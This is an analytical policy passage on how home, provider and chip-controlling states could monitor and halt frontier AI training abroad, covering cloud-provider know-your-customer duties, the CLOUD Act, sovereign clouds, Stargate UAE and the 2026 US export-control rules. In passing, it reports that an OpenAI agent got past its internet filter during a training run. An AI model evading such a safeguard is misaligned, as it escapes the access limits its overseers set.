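States may regulate their own companies' conduct abroad, so a cloud provider's home country could order the provider to watch for training runs on foreign soil and stop them. At Stargate UAE, where Oracle supplies the cloud, that country is the United States. A cloud provider assigns chips to customers, bills them for the hours, and can usually withdraw access to the chips from an office in another country. It can also close a single account, whereas a host government that cuts the power to a data center cuts off every customer there.

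### Using the provider as an intermediary

Governments often make private companies check on their customers. Banks have to verify who opens an account and report suspicious payments, and airlines have to identify passengers and turn some of them away. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar responsibilities for cloud providers, divided into four roles.

A provider would secure the cluster against theft of model weights and keep records of who rented how much computing capacity. It would verify customers' statements, for example by checking whether a company that claimed to be running a chatbot was really training a large model. It would enforce the rules by refusing, slowing or ending service to customers that broke them. In many cases the provider would keep its records private until a regulator had legal grounds to ask for them, but a law could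 require it to report very large runs without a request.

One advantage is that regulators would have few companies to deal with. Far fewer firms can host frontier training than can run a bank, and each may serve several developers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adds that a government can't recall a chip once it has been exported, whereas a cloud customer has only temporary access, which the provider can suspend at any time.

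Providers already keep detailed records and routinely close accounts, but they are less prepared to protect model weights. Heim and colleagues judge that providers' guards, firewalls and separation of customers are probably enough against opportunistic thieves, but not against government-backed hackers. A provider state could require stronger protection at its companies' foreign sites, which would matter most where the host government itself might want the weights.

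### What a provider can see

| Information | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting the chips | Yes, with false details |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Whether a large run was possible, and its maximum size | Hardly, because the provider supplies and bills for them |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips are working together, as they do in training | Yes, but the run becomes less efficient |
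| Activity inside each chip | A closer estimate of the operations performed | Yes, but the run becomes less efficient |
| Code, training data and weights | What the customer is building | Providers normally do not look at these |

To estimate a run's size, a provider multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the chips reach, and the running time. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips with a top speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and runs them at 40 percent of that speed for 24 days. The total is just over 10^26 FLOP, enough to cross California's threshold. At 30 percent, it would be about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold. The provider can narrow this uncertainty by using the chips' built-in counters, which record how many instructions the chips have carried out.

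Such a total is only an upper limit for any one model, because the customer might have trained several small models in the same period. The provider also has to work out what kind of task the chips are running. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to follow a recognisable pattern: tens of thousands of chips running at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data in regular ways and sending little to the outside world. In one experiment they cite, software trained on technical data from more than 3,000 AI tasks could tell ten types of model apart with 95 percent accuracy.

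That result is less useful than it looks. The researchers had mostly generated the tasks themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and distinguishing types of model is different from distinguishing training from inference. Even a 5 percent error rate would cause trouble, because a provider running 1,000 large tasks, ten of them frontier training runs, would wrongly flag about 50 of the others.

Training has probably also become harder to recognise since 2024, because much of reinforcement learning looks like inference to an outside observer and some of it uses the internet. The OpenAI agent that got past its internet filter in September 2026 was in a training run at the time. A provider looking for steady computation with little outside traffic could miss such a run.

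A developer could also split a run between providers, training for two weeks on one company's cluster and then moving the checkpoint to another's, so that each provider would see only part of the total computation. Heim and colleagues reply that the next generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below a threshold set just above current models. Their argument holds for a very large run, but a developer could hide a run that was only 50 percent over the threshold by using two providers. A rule based on cluster size as well as total computation would be harder to avoid, since a developer that wants to finish quickly has to rent many chips at once.

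### What a provider can't infer

None of this information shows what a model can do. Two developers could each use 10^26 FLOP on identical chips, one training on virology papers and the other on customer-service calls, and their bills would look the same. Telling the two models apart would require testing them, which an ordinary contract gives the provider no right to do. Heim and colleagues don't propose giving it that right.

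A case from 2025 shows how little a provider may know about its customers' work. In August the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's content, and in September it disabled some of the services. It could have disabled them at any time while the unit was a customer, but it learned of a reason to do so only from the journalists' reporting.

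Confidential computing might eventually give providers a little more information. It relies on a sealed part of the chip that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's owner but can issue a signed statement about what has run there. A developer could use it to prove that a checkpoint got a particular score on a particular safety test, without revealing the weights. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose. An authority would still have to choose the test and decide which score was too high.

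A provider can therefore do two of the four tasks. It can discover that a large run is probably under way and stop the run on its own machines. It can't assess the model or supply the evidence for a trigger determination, so a provider state that relied on the provider alone would have to base a halt order on the amount of computation. If the developer's home state or a testing institute supplied a finding about the model, the provider could carry out the resulting order within minutes.

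The home country could also stop a training run more cleanly than the host could, because the provider can end one customer's tasks, block that customer's access to the stored checkpoints, and leave the files intact for investigators. But the order would also have to apply to any other provider with which the developer kept a checkpoint.

### How much foreign compute do American companies run?

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often a provider state could use this route. They searched for projects in 193 countries in 2024, using an AI search tool and then ordinary searches where it found nothing clear, and checked the entries by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total, and recorded which company ran each site or supplied cloud services there.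 Because few projects publish their number of chips, they used reported investment to estimate computing capacity.

| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Same country as the site, except China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
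| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five of the projects, but those projects made up nearly half of the investment because they tended to be the expensive ones. In 26 countries, every operator that Richardson and colleagues could link to an investment was American. In eight others, mostly in Africa and South Asia, every such operator was Chinese.

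The large unidentified share makes these numbers uncertain. If American companies ran all of the unidentified projects, their share of investment would rise from 48 to 84 percent. The search may also have skewed the sample, since the standard question asked whether a country had "sovereign compute projects", which favours government-backed sites over ordinary commercial ones. Public information about Chinese data centers is scarce, so the Chinese share is probably too low.

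The study's data are also old, since collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the partners announced Stargate UAE or Stargate Norway. The version that Richardson and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 has the same 775 projects and 48 percent figure. A single 5-gigawatt campus could shift the shares noticeably, so the study is better evidence of a pattern than of the current position.

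Richardson and colleagues also combine their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. By adding 48 percent of the remainder, they calculate that the American government might claim authority over 76 percent of global capacity. This figure is very rough because it mixes one firm's measure of existing capacity with planned investment. As the researchers acknowledge, a legal claim is also not the same as control, which depends on whether the company cooperates and what the host country does.

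*AI Compute Sovereignty*, an Oxford census by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, records how much computing capacity is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the chips. These can be different countries, as they are at Stargate UAE.

The census extends the 2023 count of cloud regions from six companies to nine, which together have about 70 percent of the world market. A cloud region is a group of large data centers that a provider offers to customers as one location. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers found 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips available. Those 132 regions were spread over 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centers on their own soil that were run by their own companies.

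The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that the data come from the companies' public websites and customer menus. The new census, like the earlier one, therefore leaves out private clusters and does not count the chips in each region. It also omits small local clouds. Both studies suggest that a data center's location is a poor guide to who runs it, and that the operator is often an American company.

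### Data in Dublin and the CLOUD Act

In a dispute over email, American courts first considered whether US law applies to a provider's foreign data centers. In December 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft customer's account in a drug investigation. Microsoft kept the emails in Dublin and refused to produce them, although its American staff could retrieve them from the United States. In 2016 an appeals court ruled for Microsoft because Congress had not written the 1986 statute behind the warrant to apply to data abroad. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. A month later Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which extended the statute to data stored abroad, and the court dropped the case.

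Under the CLOUD Act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. With the right court order, investigators could obtain records from Oracle in the United States showing how many chips a customer had used in Abu Dhabi and for how long, without sending anyone there.

The Act would be a poor tool for monitoring training runs in general. Investigators need a criminal case, and they normally need a warrant based on probable cause to get a customer's stored content. Training a dangerous model is not in itself a federal crime. The Act also doesn't require providers to decrypt files, so a checkpoint would remain unreadable if only the developer held the keys. It covers services offered to the public, and lawyers could dispute whether a cluster built for one customer qualifies. It doesn't authorize anyone to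 stop a computation. But Congress did establish the useful principle that a provider's duty can depend on its control of a machine rather than the machine's location.

### Cutting off a customer

Microsoft's treatment of an Indian oil refiner in July 2025 shows how fast a provider can withdraw service across a border. On 18 July the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, which runs a 400,000-barrel-a-day refinery and is partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. According to Nayara's statement in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), the company lost access to its own data and to tools it had paid for. Employees could not read their official email. Nayara sued in Delhi. It objected to Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, as S&P Global reported, and argued that they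 did not apply under Indian or American law.

Microsoft restored all services within days, shortly before the court was due to hear the case, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). Nayara thanked the court for its intervention and said the court had disposed of the petition in the company's favour, in a statement quoted in WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). Its lawyer, however, said the judge considered the matter closed once the services were back, according to LatestLY's *Microsoft Restores Services to Nayara Energy After Legal Dispute*. None of these reports mentions a ruling on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the service.

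The sanctions in this case were European, although it is sometimes told as an example of American power over foreign computing. The EU was neither the provider state nor the host, but it had influence over Microsoft because the company does a great deal of business in Europe. Bizz Buzz's *Microsoft Restores Services to Nayara Energy Amid EU Sanctions* quotes Microsoft as saying, after it had reconnected Nayara, that it was still discussing continuity of service with the EU. Microsoft reversed its decision in less than two weeks, and a legal challenge in the customer's country may also have contributed. A provider that halted a training run could come under similar pressure from several governments at once.

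American sanctions led to another disconnection that year. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and in May AP reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account. Microsoft denied that it had ever suspended its services to the court as a whole. This case is closer to what a provider state would do with a halt order, but it concerned one person's email. Neither episode involved a training cluster, where a customer would have far more money at stake and more reason to resist.

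### The customer-identity rule that stalled

The United States came close to giving cloud providers a formal role in monitoring foreign training. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules for checking the identity of foreign cloud customers, mainly to catch hackers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 extended the planned rules to training runs. The department published a proposal covering both in January 2024.

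American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identities of all foreign customers and their real owners. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a very large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. As Heim and colleagues explain, the government could have told a provider to limit or close accounts, but only where foreign customers had a demonstrated pattern of cyberattacks. It could not have ordered a provider to stop a foreign customer's training run merely because the model might be misused later.

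The proposal would have treated OpenAI's runs in Abu Dhabi differently depending on which company signed the contract. If OpenAI itself had rented the cluster from Oracle, Oracle would have had nothing to report, because its customer would have been American. A subsidiary registered in Abu Dhabi would probably have counted as foreign. The separate proposal on reports by developers covered the American parent but might have missed the subsidiary, so the two rules together would have left few gaps.

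Neither took effect. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had criticised the identity checks as ineffective against hackers, harmful to privacy and bad for American cloud companies abroad. The department had issued no final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training. Trump's own 2021 order still allowed the department to finalise the identity checks, but it appears not to have done so. The chip-export rule of November 2026 includes some customer checks. Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend the original proposal to American customers, because a dangerous model can just as easily come from a domestic developer.

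### Privacy and foreign trust

Customers of a cloud company may not want it to monitor their work for a government. Supporters of the intermediary role answer that providers would need to collect little new information, since they already record chips and hours for billing. They add that only a few large companies would be affected, and that privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR mainly protect individuals. These points address personal privacy well but trade secrets less well, because competitors could infer from a run's size and timing when to expect a new model, and some cloud providers develop competing models themselves. A rule could limit the problem by requiring reports only above a high compute threshold and sending them only to the regulator.

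Foreign customers also have reason to worry that the provider's government might use safety reporting as a cover for spying. American intelligence law already lets the government demand data from cloud companies. In 2022 it ordered Microsoft to give access to more than 42,000 accounts, according to Heim and colleagues. They also point to a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. In June 2025 a representative of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that data in France would be protected from American authorities, according to ciphertalk in the blog *Sovereign Compute*.

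If American providers had to report on their customers and foreign providers did not, some customers would leave, and the United States would lose the connection to them that it was trying to use. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of an allied customer's own country, which would then share some of the information with Washington. They also propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering, to keep developers from moving to a provider from a laxer country. They concede that governments agree more readily about terrorist financing than about the risks of AI.

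Confidential computing would reassure foreign customers, because a provider can't hand over data it is unable to read. But it would also keep the provider from verifying anything beyond the size and pattern of a run, unless the customer agreed to supply proof.

### Sovereign clouds

Some governments are trying to escape the provider's home law altogether. Keeping data within the country isn't enough. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes products from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that restrict where a model runs, but such a setting determines only the host state and leaves the provider's home state unchanged.

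France has gone further with SecNumCloud, a government security label for cloud services that is meant to protect sensitive data from foreign laws that apply across borders (*Sovereign 2.0*, 2026). Its rules require a European headquarters and cap any single non-European owner's stake at 24 percent. In March 2026, the heads of 25 European cloud companies asked the EU to apply tests of ownership and "effective control" to the cloud market in its planned Cloud and AI Development Act, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* reports that the proposed Act has four levels of sovereignty and would largely exclude non-European providers from sensitive work.

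American companies have responded with sovereign products of their own. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products increase local control but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. In one common arrangement, a local firm runs the data center and deals with the customers, while the American company licenses the software. An American order to close an account would have no direct effect, because the account would be with a French or German company. The United States could still try to act through the software license or the chips.

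For frontier training, this is more a future problem than a present one. Sovereign clouds mainly serve ministries, hospitals and banks, and an American developer has no obvious reason to choose one for a large run. Newer providers such as Nscale and Core42 may matter sooner as they grow. Nscale is British and Core42 is Emirati, and neither country requires its cloud companies to report training runs.

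### Developers that own their clusters

The approach depends on the provider being independent enough to report on its customer. Google and Meta train in data centers they run themselves, so the company that should report a violation would be the one committing it. Close partnerships raise a milder form of this concern. Amazon, for instance, has invested heavily in Anthropic and would lose money if it stopped Anthropic's training.

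Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal clusters, so that a company couldn't avoid them by claiming to have no customers. They also suggest whistleblower protection, direct inspections, and licences that a provider could lose for false reports. These measures could work at home, but inspecting a foreign site would again require the host's consent. When one American company is both developer and provider, as Google would be if it trained a model at its own site in Finland, the provider state and the home state are the same, so the US government would gain no second source of information about the run and no second company to carry out a halt order.

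Stargate UAE falls in between. Oracle is a separate company with its own staff and records, but OpenAI is a joint operator of the cluster as well as its main user. The partners have not published how they divide control of the machines. If OpenAI's engineers administer the system that assigns the chips, Oracle might need their help to end a run, unless it disconnected the equipment.

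## What can the country that controls the chips do?

The United States claims authority over advanced AI chips wherever they are, even when an Emirati company owns them and runs them for an Emirati customer. The claim can therefore cover training runs with no American developer or cloud provider. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, exercises this authority through the Export Administration Regulations, which set out who needs a licence for which goods. In July 2026, BIS let selected companies bring chips into the Emirates without a licence, and in November it began to restrict which customers foreign data centers may serve.

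### How American law follows a chip

The regulations apply to three kinds of event. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, so G42 could need a licence from Washington to move servers from Abu Dhabi to Kenya. A transfer within a country is a change in who uses an item or what they use it for, for example if G42 sold the servers to another company in Abu Dhabi.

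Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States, but the foreign direct product rule still brings them under American law. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that this kind of rule covers foreign-made goods, even those with no American content, if they are the direct product of American software or technology, or of a factory whose essential equipment is American. A controlled chip remains subject to the regulations after it is installed in a foreign server, according to the National Law Review (2026).

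Since November 2023, the rules have also depended on the buyer's home country. BIS began requiring a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). This was meant to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. The same rule required licences for exports to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but BIS would normally approve applications for ordinary customers there.

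Other governments don't have to accept that a chip's origin gives Washington lasting authority over it. Companies obey US export rules mainly because they want to keep buying American chips. BIS can refuse future licences or put a company on its Entity List, which cuts it off from controlled American goods. It can also fine companies with assets in the United States. BIS has an export control officer in the Emirates, but inspecting a data center there would need the Emirati government's consent.

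### Licence-free chips for the Emirates

The rule of 10 July 2026 kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the Emirates but exempted the most important recipients. Those recipients appear in the official text, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, in the Federal Register.

| Recipient | Can it receive advanced chips without a licence? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
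| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | The exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives further notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes, with their subsidiaries | No expiry date |
| MGX | No | BIS intends to review its applications favourably |
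| Any other company | No | It can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days |

OpenAI and Oracle, the two operators of Stargate UAE, are on the list, as is its builder, G42. Anthropic is not, although MGX has invested in it.

The exemption applies only if the final recipient of the chips and every end user are on the list of exempt companies, so Oracle could not use its exemption to bring in chips for an unlisted company. The regulations' restrictions on dangerous uses and users, such as weapons programmes, still apply. The rule refers to the technology framework that the two governments agreed in May 2025, but it does not make the exemption depend on any promise in it. The rule also doesn't require companies to report training runs, submit checkpoints for testing or admit inspectors.

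Washington thereby gave up an opportunity to set such terms. A company that needs a licence has to tell the government what it plans to do, and the government can attach conditions to its approval. In 2024 BIS created a special authorisation for foreign data centers that could require on-site inspections by American officials, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Officials could also have barred an approved site from providing computing power above set limits to customers of concern. BIS abolished that authorisation in November 2026. The July rule will eliminate about 50 licence applications a year across all kinds of goods, according to an estimate in the Federal Register. That is a modest reduction in paperwork, but a single application could have covered a cluster large enough for frontier training.

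### Making G42 American

According to the preamble to the July rule, G42 and Core42 will have to apply for approval to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The operative text contains the expiry date but does not mention nationality. BIS could therefore extend the exemption even if the companies stayed Emirati, and without a notice from BIS the exemption would lapse even if they had become American.

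Neither part of the rule defines a US company. G42 could place the group under a new parent company registered in Delaware, move its headquarters to the United States, or sell a majority of its shares to Americans. Under the test in *Barcelona Traction*, a company has the nationality of the country where it is registered. American chip controls usually depend instead on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A Delaware company run from Abu Dhabi might therefore be American under *Barcelona Traction* but Emirati under the chip controls.

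Suppose Core42 registered in Delaware and rented its Abu Dhabi cluster to OpenAI. The developer, the cloud provider and the chips would then all be under American authority, and the Emirates would be only the host state. Congress could regulate Core42's conduct abroad, and American courts could order it to disclose its customer records, as they can with Oracle. Washington could also order Core42 to halt a training run without relying on a foreign company's cooperation.

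The Emirates would still control the land, the electricity and the police. If Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser, kept control of G42, he would also control the new American company. If he and Washington gave managers in Abu Dhabi conflicting instructions, the managers might well follow his, since American officials could not arrest them there. The change would therefore give the United States a much better legal claim than it has now, and somewhat more practical power.

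Losing the exemption would not force either company to return its chips or switch them off, because the exemption applies to receiving chips. But most of the chips for the full gigawatt at Stargate UAE would probably arrive after the deadline. OpenAI or Oracle might be able to receive them under their own exemptions if G42 was not a recipient or end user. G42 could also remain Emirati and apply for approval, so the clause gives it a strong reason to change nationality but does not force it to.

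### The November rule on remote access

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in another country. BIS (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. The agency described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that officials disagreed about issuing it.

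The United States now requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the "total processing performance" of a group of chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Alibaba therefore falls under the rule despite its Cayman registration.

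The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data center in Germany has used its chips for European customers and then rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Germany, and the operator needs an American licence. This applies even though the chips do not move, and even if the operator bought them from someone else years earlier. WilmerHale points out that the rule has no exception for sites run by American companies, so Amazon would need a licence for the same customer at its data centers in Ireland.

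BIS adds up the capacity that a customer uses at "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as one. The link can be physical or digital, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A Chinese developer that divided a run between two sites of 500 chips each would still have all 1,000 chips counted together, because using the sites together would link them. It might still be able to carry out separate runs at unlinked sites.

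A licence is also required if a customer from another country is training a model for a Chinese company or supplying one to it. The sender is expected to ask the data center how it checks its customers and who owns them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowing of a prohibited use includes being aware that one is highly probable. If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the sender knew of a prohibited use unless the sender resolves the doubt first.

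Data centers that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. That is enough time for four three-week training runs. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "significant volume", though 12 million TPP is the obvious reading.

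A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will end up with prohibited users. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the sender reports every month. According to the National Law Review, the reports list the companies involved, their ultimate parents, the destination, and the type and number of chips. Over time, BIS could use them to estimate how much computing capacity American companies have in Malaysia. The July rule does not require such monthly reports for the Emirates.

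### What 12 million TPP can train

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750, citing TechCrunch. Newer chips have higher TPPs, so fewer of them would reach the threshold.

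At 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. In a year, they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. They would need more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26.

The match with the EU threshold is only approximate. An H100 can do 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and both speeds produce the same TPP. A developer that did most of its training with 8-bit numbers could therefore pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over six months. The rule limits how much capacity a customer has at one time but not how long the customer uses it, so a company with 700 chips could pass the EU threshold by training for long enough.

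Clusters below the limit can still produce capable models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At that rate, 758 chips would need about five months to do the same training. WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low", and the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders had let companies send more than twice as much capacity without a licence. But no limit on the number of chips can reliably separate dangerous models from harmless ones, especially as training methods improve.

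### Could the rule carry a capability trigger?

The November rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing it gets, and a model's abilities do not affect the result in any of these cases:

| Training run or other use | Is a licence necessary under the data-center control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI uses 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi | No | OpenAI's headquarters are in the United States |
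| A Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary uses 1,000 H100s in Germany | Yes | The ultimate parent is Chinese and the capacity is above the threshold |
| A British company uses 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese company | Yes | The work is for a Chinese company |
| A Chinese developer uses 700 H100s at a much larger site in France | No | The capacity is below the threshold |
| A Chinese shopping site uses 1,000 H100s only to recommend products | No, if the supplier reports it to BIS | The rule exempts commercial recommender systems |

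OpenAI could therefore train a model that passed every capability trigger in its own safety policy without needing a licence under this control. A Chinese company using 1,000 H100s to train a harmless weather model would need one. (If the Chinese developer in France used more than half of the site's capacity, an older control could require a licence.)

To add a capability trigger to the rule, BIS would first have to apply the rule to all customers, including American ones. It would then have to define a new prohibited use, such as continuing to train a model after a named authority had found that the model had reached the trigger. Under its regulations, BIS already treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer that needs a licence, even when the chips stay where they are. A finding that the model had reached the trigger could count as such a change, and the operator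 would then have to stop the run or apply for a licence.

BIS could tell the operator by letter that it needs a licence. The November rule lets BIS notify individual companies that they need a licence for specified items, but only on the grounds that a data center might serve restricted customers. BIS would have to extend that power to cover dangerous models. Because it specialises in export licensing, it would also need another body to determine that a model is dangerous. A designation like the one the NSA's director makes for cyber abilities could serve as that determination.

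Early access to the model would need a separate condition. OpenAI, Oracle and G42 don't need licences for chips in the Emirates, so BIS can't use a licence to require that checkpoints be submitted. It could instead make submitting them a condition of staying on the July list. BIS has imposed demanding conditions on buyers before. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed some chip sales to China only if the recipient screened its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

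The AI Diffusion Rule, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, came closer to regulating models themselves. It controlled the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). A related foreign direct product rule could bring weights produced abroad under American law. The weights control still relied on a compute threshold, and it governed where a developer could send a model after training. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the weights control ended with the formal rescission in November 2026.

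A trigger based on chip controls would be harder to escape than an order from the host or from a single cloud provider, because a developer that moved a checkpoint from Abu Dhabi to Norway would probably find American-controlled chips in both places. If the rule followed the model from site to site, the developer would be limited to smuggled chips, foreign chips outside American control, or operators willing to break the rule. The penalties could also be severe. The maximum civil fine under American export law is the greater of a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction. If a court counted the full price of 50,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, the maximum fine would be $3 billion.

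Even so, BIS cannot remotely turn off the chips in Abu Dhabi, and refusing to license further sales would take effect long after a three-week run had finished. BIS would still need the developer, the operator or the host to stop the computation.

### Does the statute allow control of a computing service?

BIS issues these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the Act authorises the president to regulate exports of technologies and other items, and certain high-risk activities of Americans. When a Malaysian company rents computing capacity to a Chinese customer, that is not obviously an export or an activity of Americans.

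BIS used to take a narrower view of its authority. It advised companies that a provider of computational capacity was not subject to the regulations because it was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user (quoted by WilmerHale). The agency also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its authority to cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026), but it has not become law. A company challenging the November rule could cite BIS's support for the bill as evidence that the existing statute does not give the agency this authority.

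The government answers that it is regulating the chips. The rule describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to TechCrunch, as quoted by The Vanguard USA. Export law has long restricted how goods are used after delivery. For example, a buyer who may use a machine in a car factory may still need a licence to use it for missiles. The regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user. Renting out the chips fits that definition if the Chinese customer counts as an end user.

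This argument is strong for a new shipment to a data center that has already signed a large Chinese customer, because the shipment is an ordinary export, re-export or transfer of goods with a known purpose. It is weaker for chips that have been in Germany for two years, because the operator still owns and runs them, and under BIS's earlier advice the customer receives a service, not an item. The rule's treatment of existing services adds to the doubt because, as WilmerHale notes, it requires these data centers to get a licence within 90 days without identifying the specific prohibition the licence would exempt them from.

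Courts might take a long time to settle the question. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from much of the law that companies normally use to challenge federal rules, so a challenger would probably have to argue that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers. Many companies will obey in the meantime, because even an operator that wins in court may need BIS's goodwill for its next order of chips.

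A capability trigger would face a harder legal test because it would restrict an American developer based on the model it was training, with no foreign adversary among the customers. The Remote Access Security Act might not help, since Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes it as covering remote access "by foreign persons". That might include a subsidiary registered in Abu Dhabi, but not OpenAI itself. Congress would need to write a different law if it wanted chip controls to stop a dangerous training run by an American developer.

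### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

The November rule was designed for cases where the state that controls the chips and the developer's home state want opposite things. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with training data on 60 hard drives in their luggage. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, and the engineers planned to take the trained model's weights home. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centers.

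If each of those 300 servers held eight H100s, a common arrangement, the cluster had about 38 million TPP, more than three times the new threshold. In this case, China is the home state, Malaysia is the host state, and the United States controls the chips. China has good reason to want its developers to have the computing power that the United States is trying to keep from them. The United States has no authority over the Chinese parent based on nationality or territory, so it has to act through the data center and its suppliers.

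An operator in Malaysia that keeps serving the Chinese customer without a licence after the 90 days may face restrictions on future exports. If it wants more Nvidia chips, it therefore has a strong reason to drop the customer. American officials can also act against particular intermediaries. According to TechCrunch's reporting in The Vanguard USA, they have wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a special entity list.

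The host government is under pressure as well. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Disclosure would help Malaysia, and perhaps the United States, find large clusters, though the Malaysian government also has its own reasons to track electricity use.

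These measures could interrupt a Chinese run without anyone establishing whether the model was dangerous. The American authorities would know where the customer was headquartered and roughly how many chips were involved, but they would have no checkpoint to test. A Chinese developer would have little reason to give one to a government trying to limit its computing power. Using the same controls for strategic competition and safety would also make it harder to persuade China that a later halt order was really about a dangerous capability.

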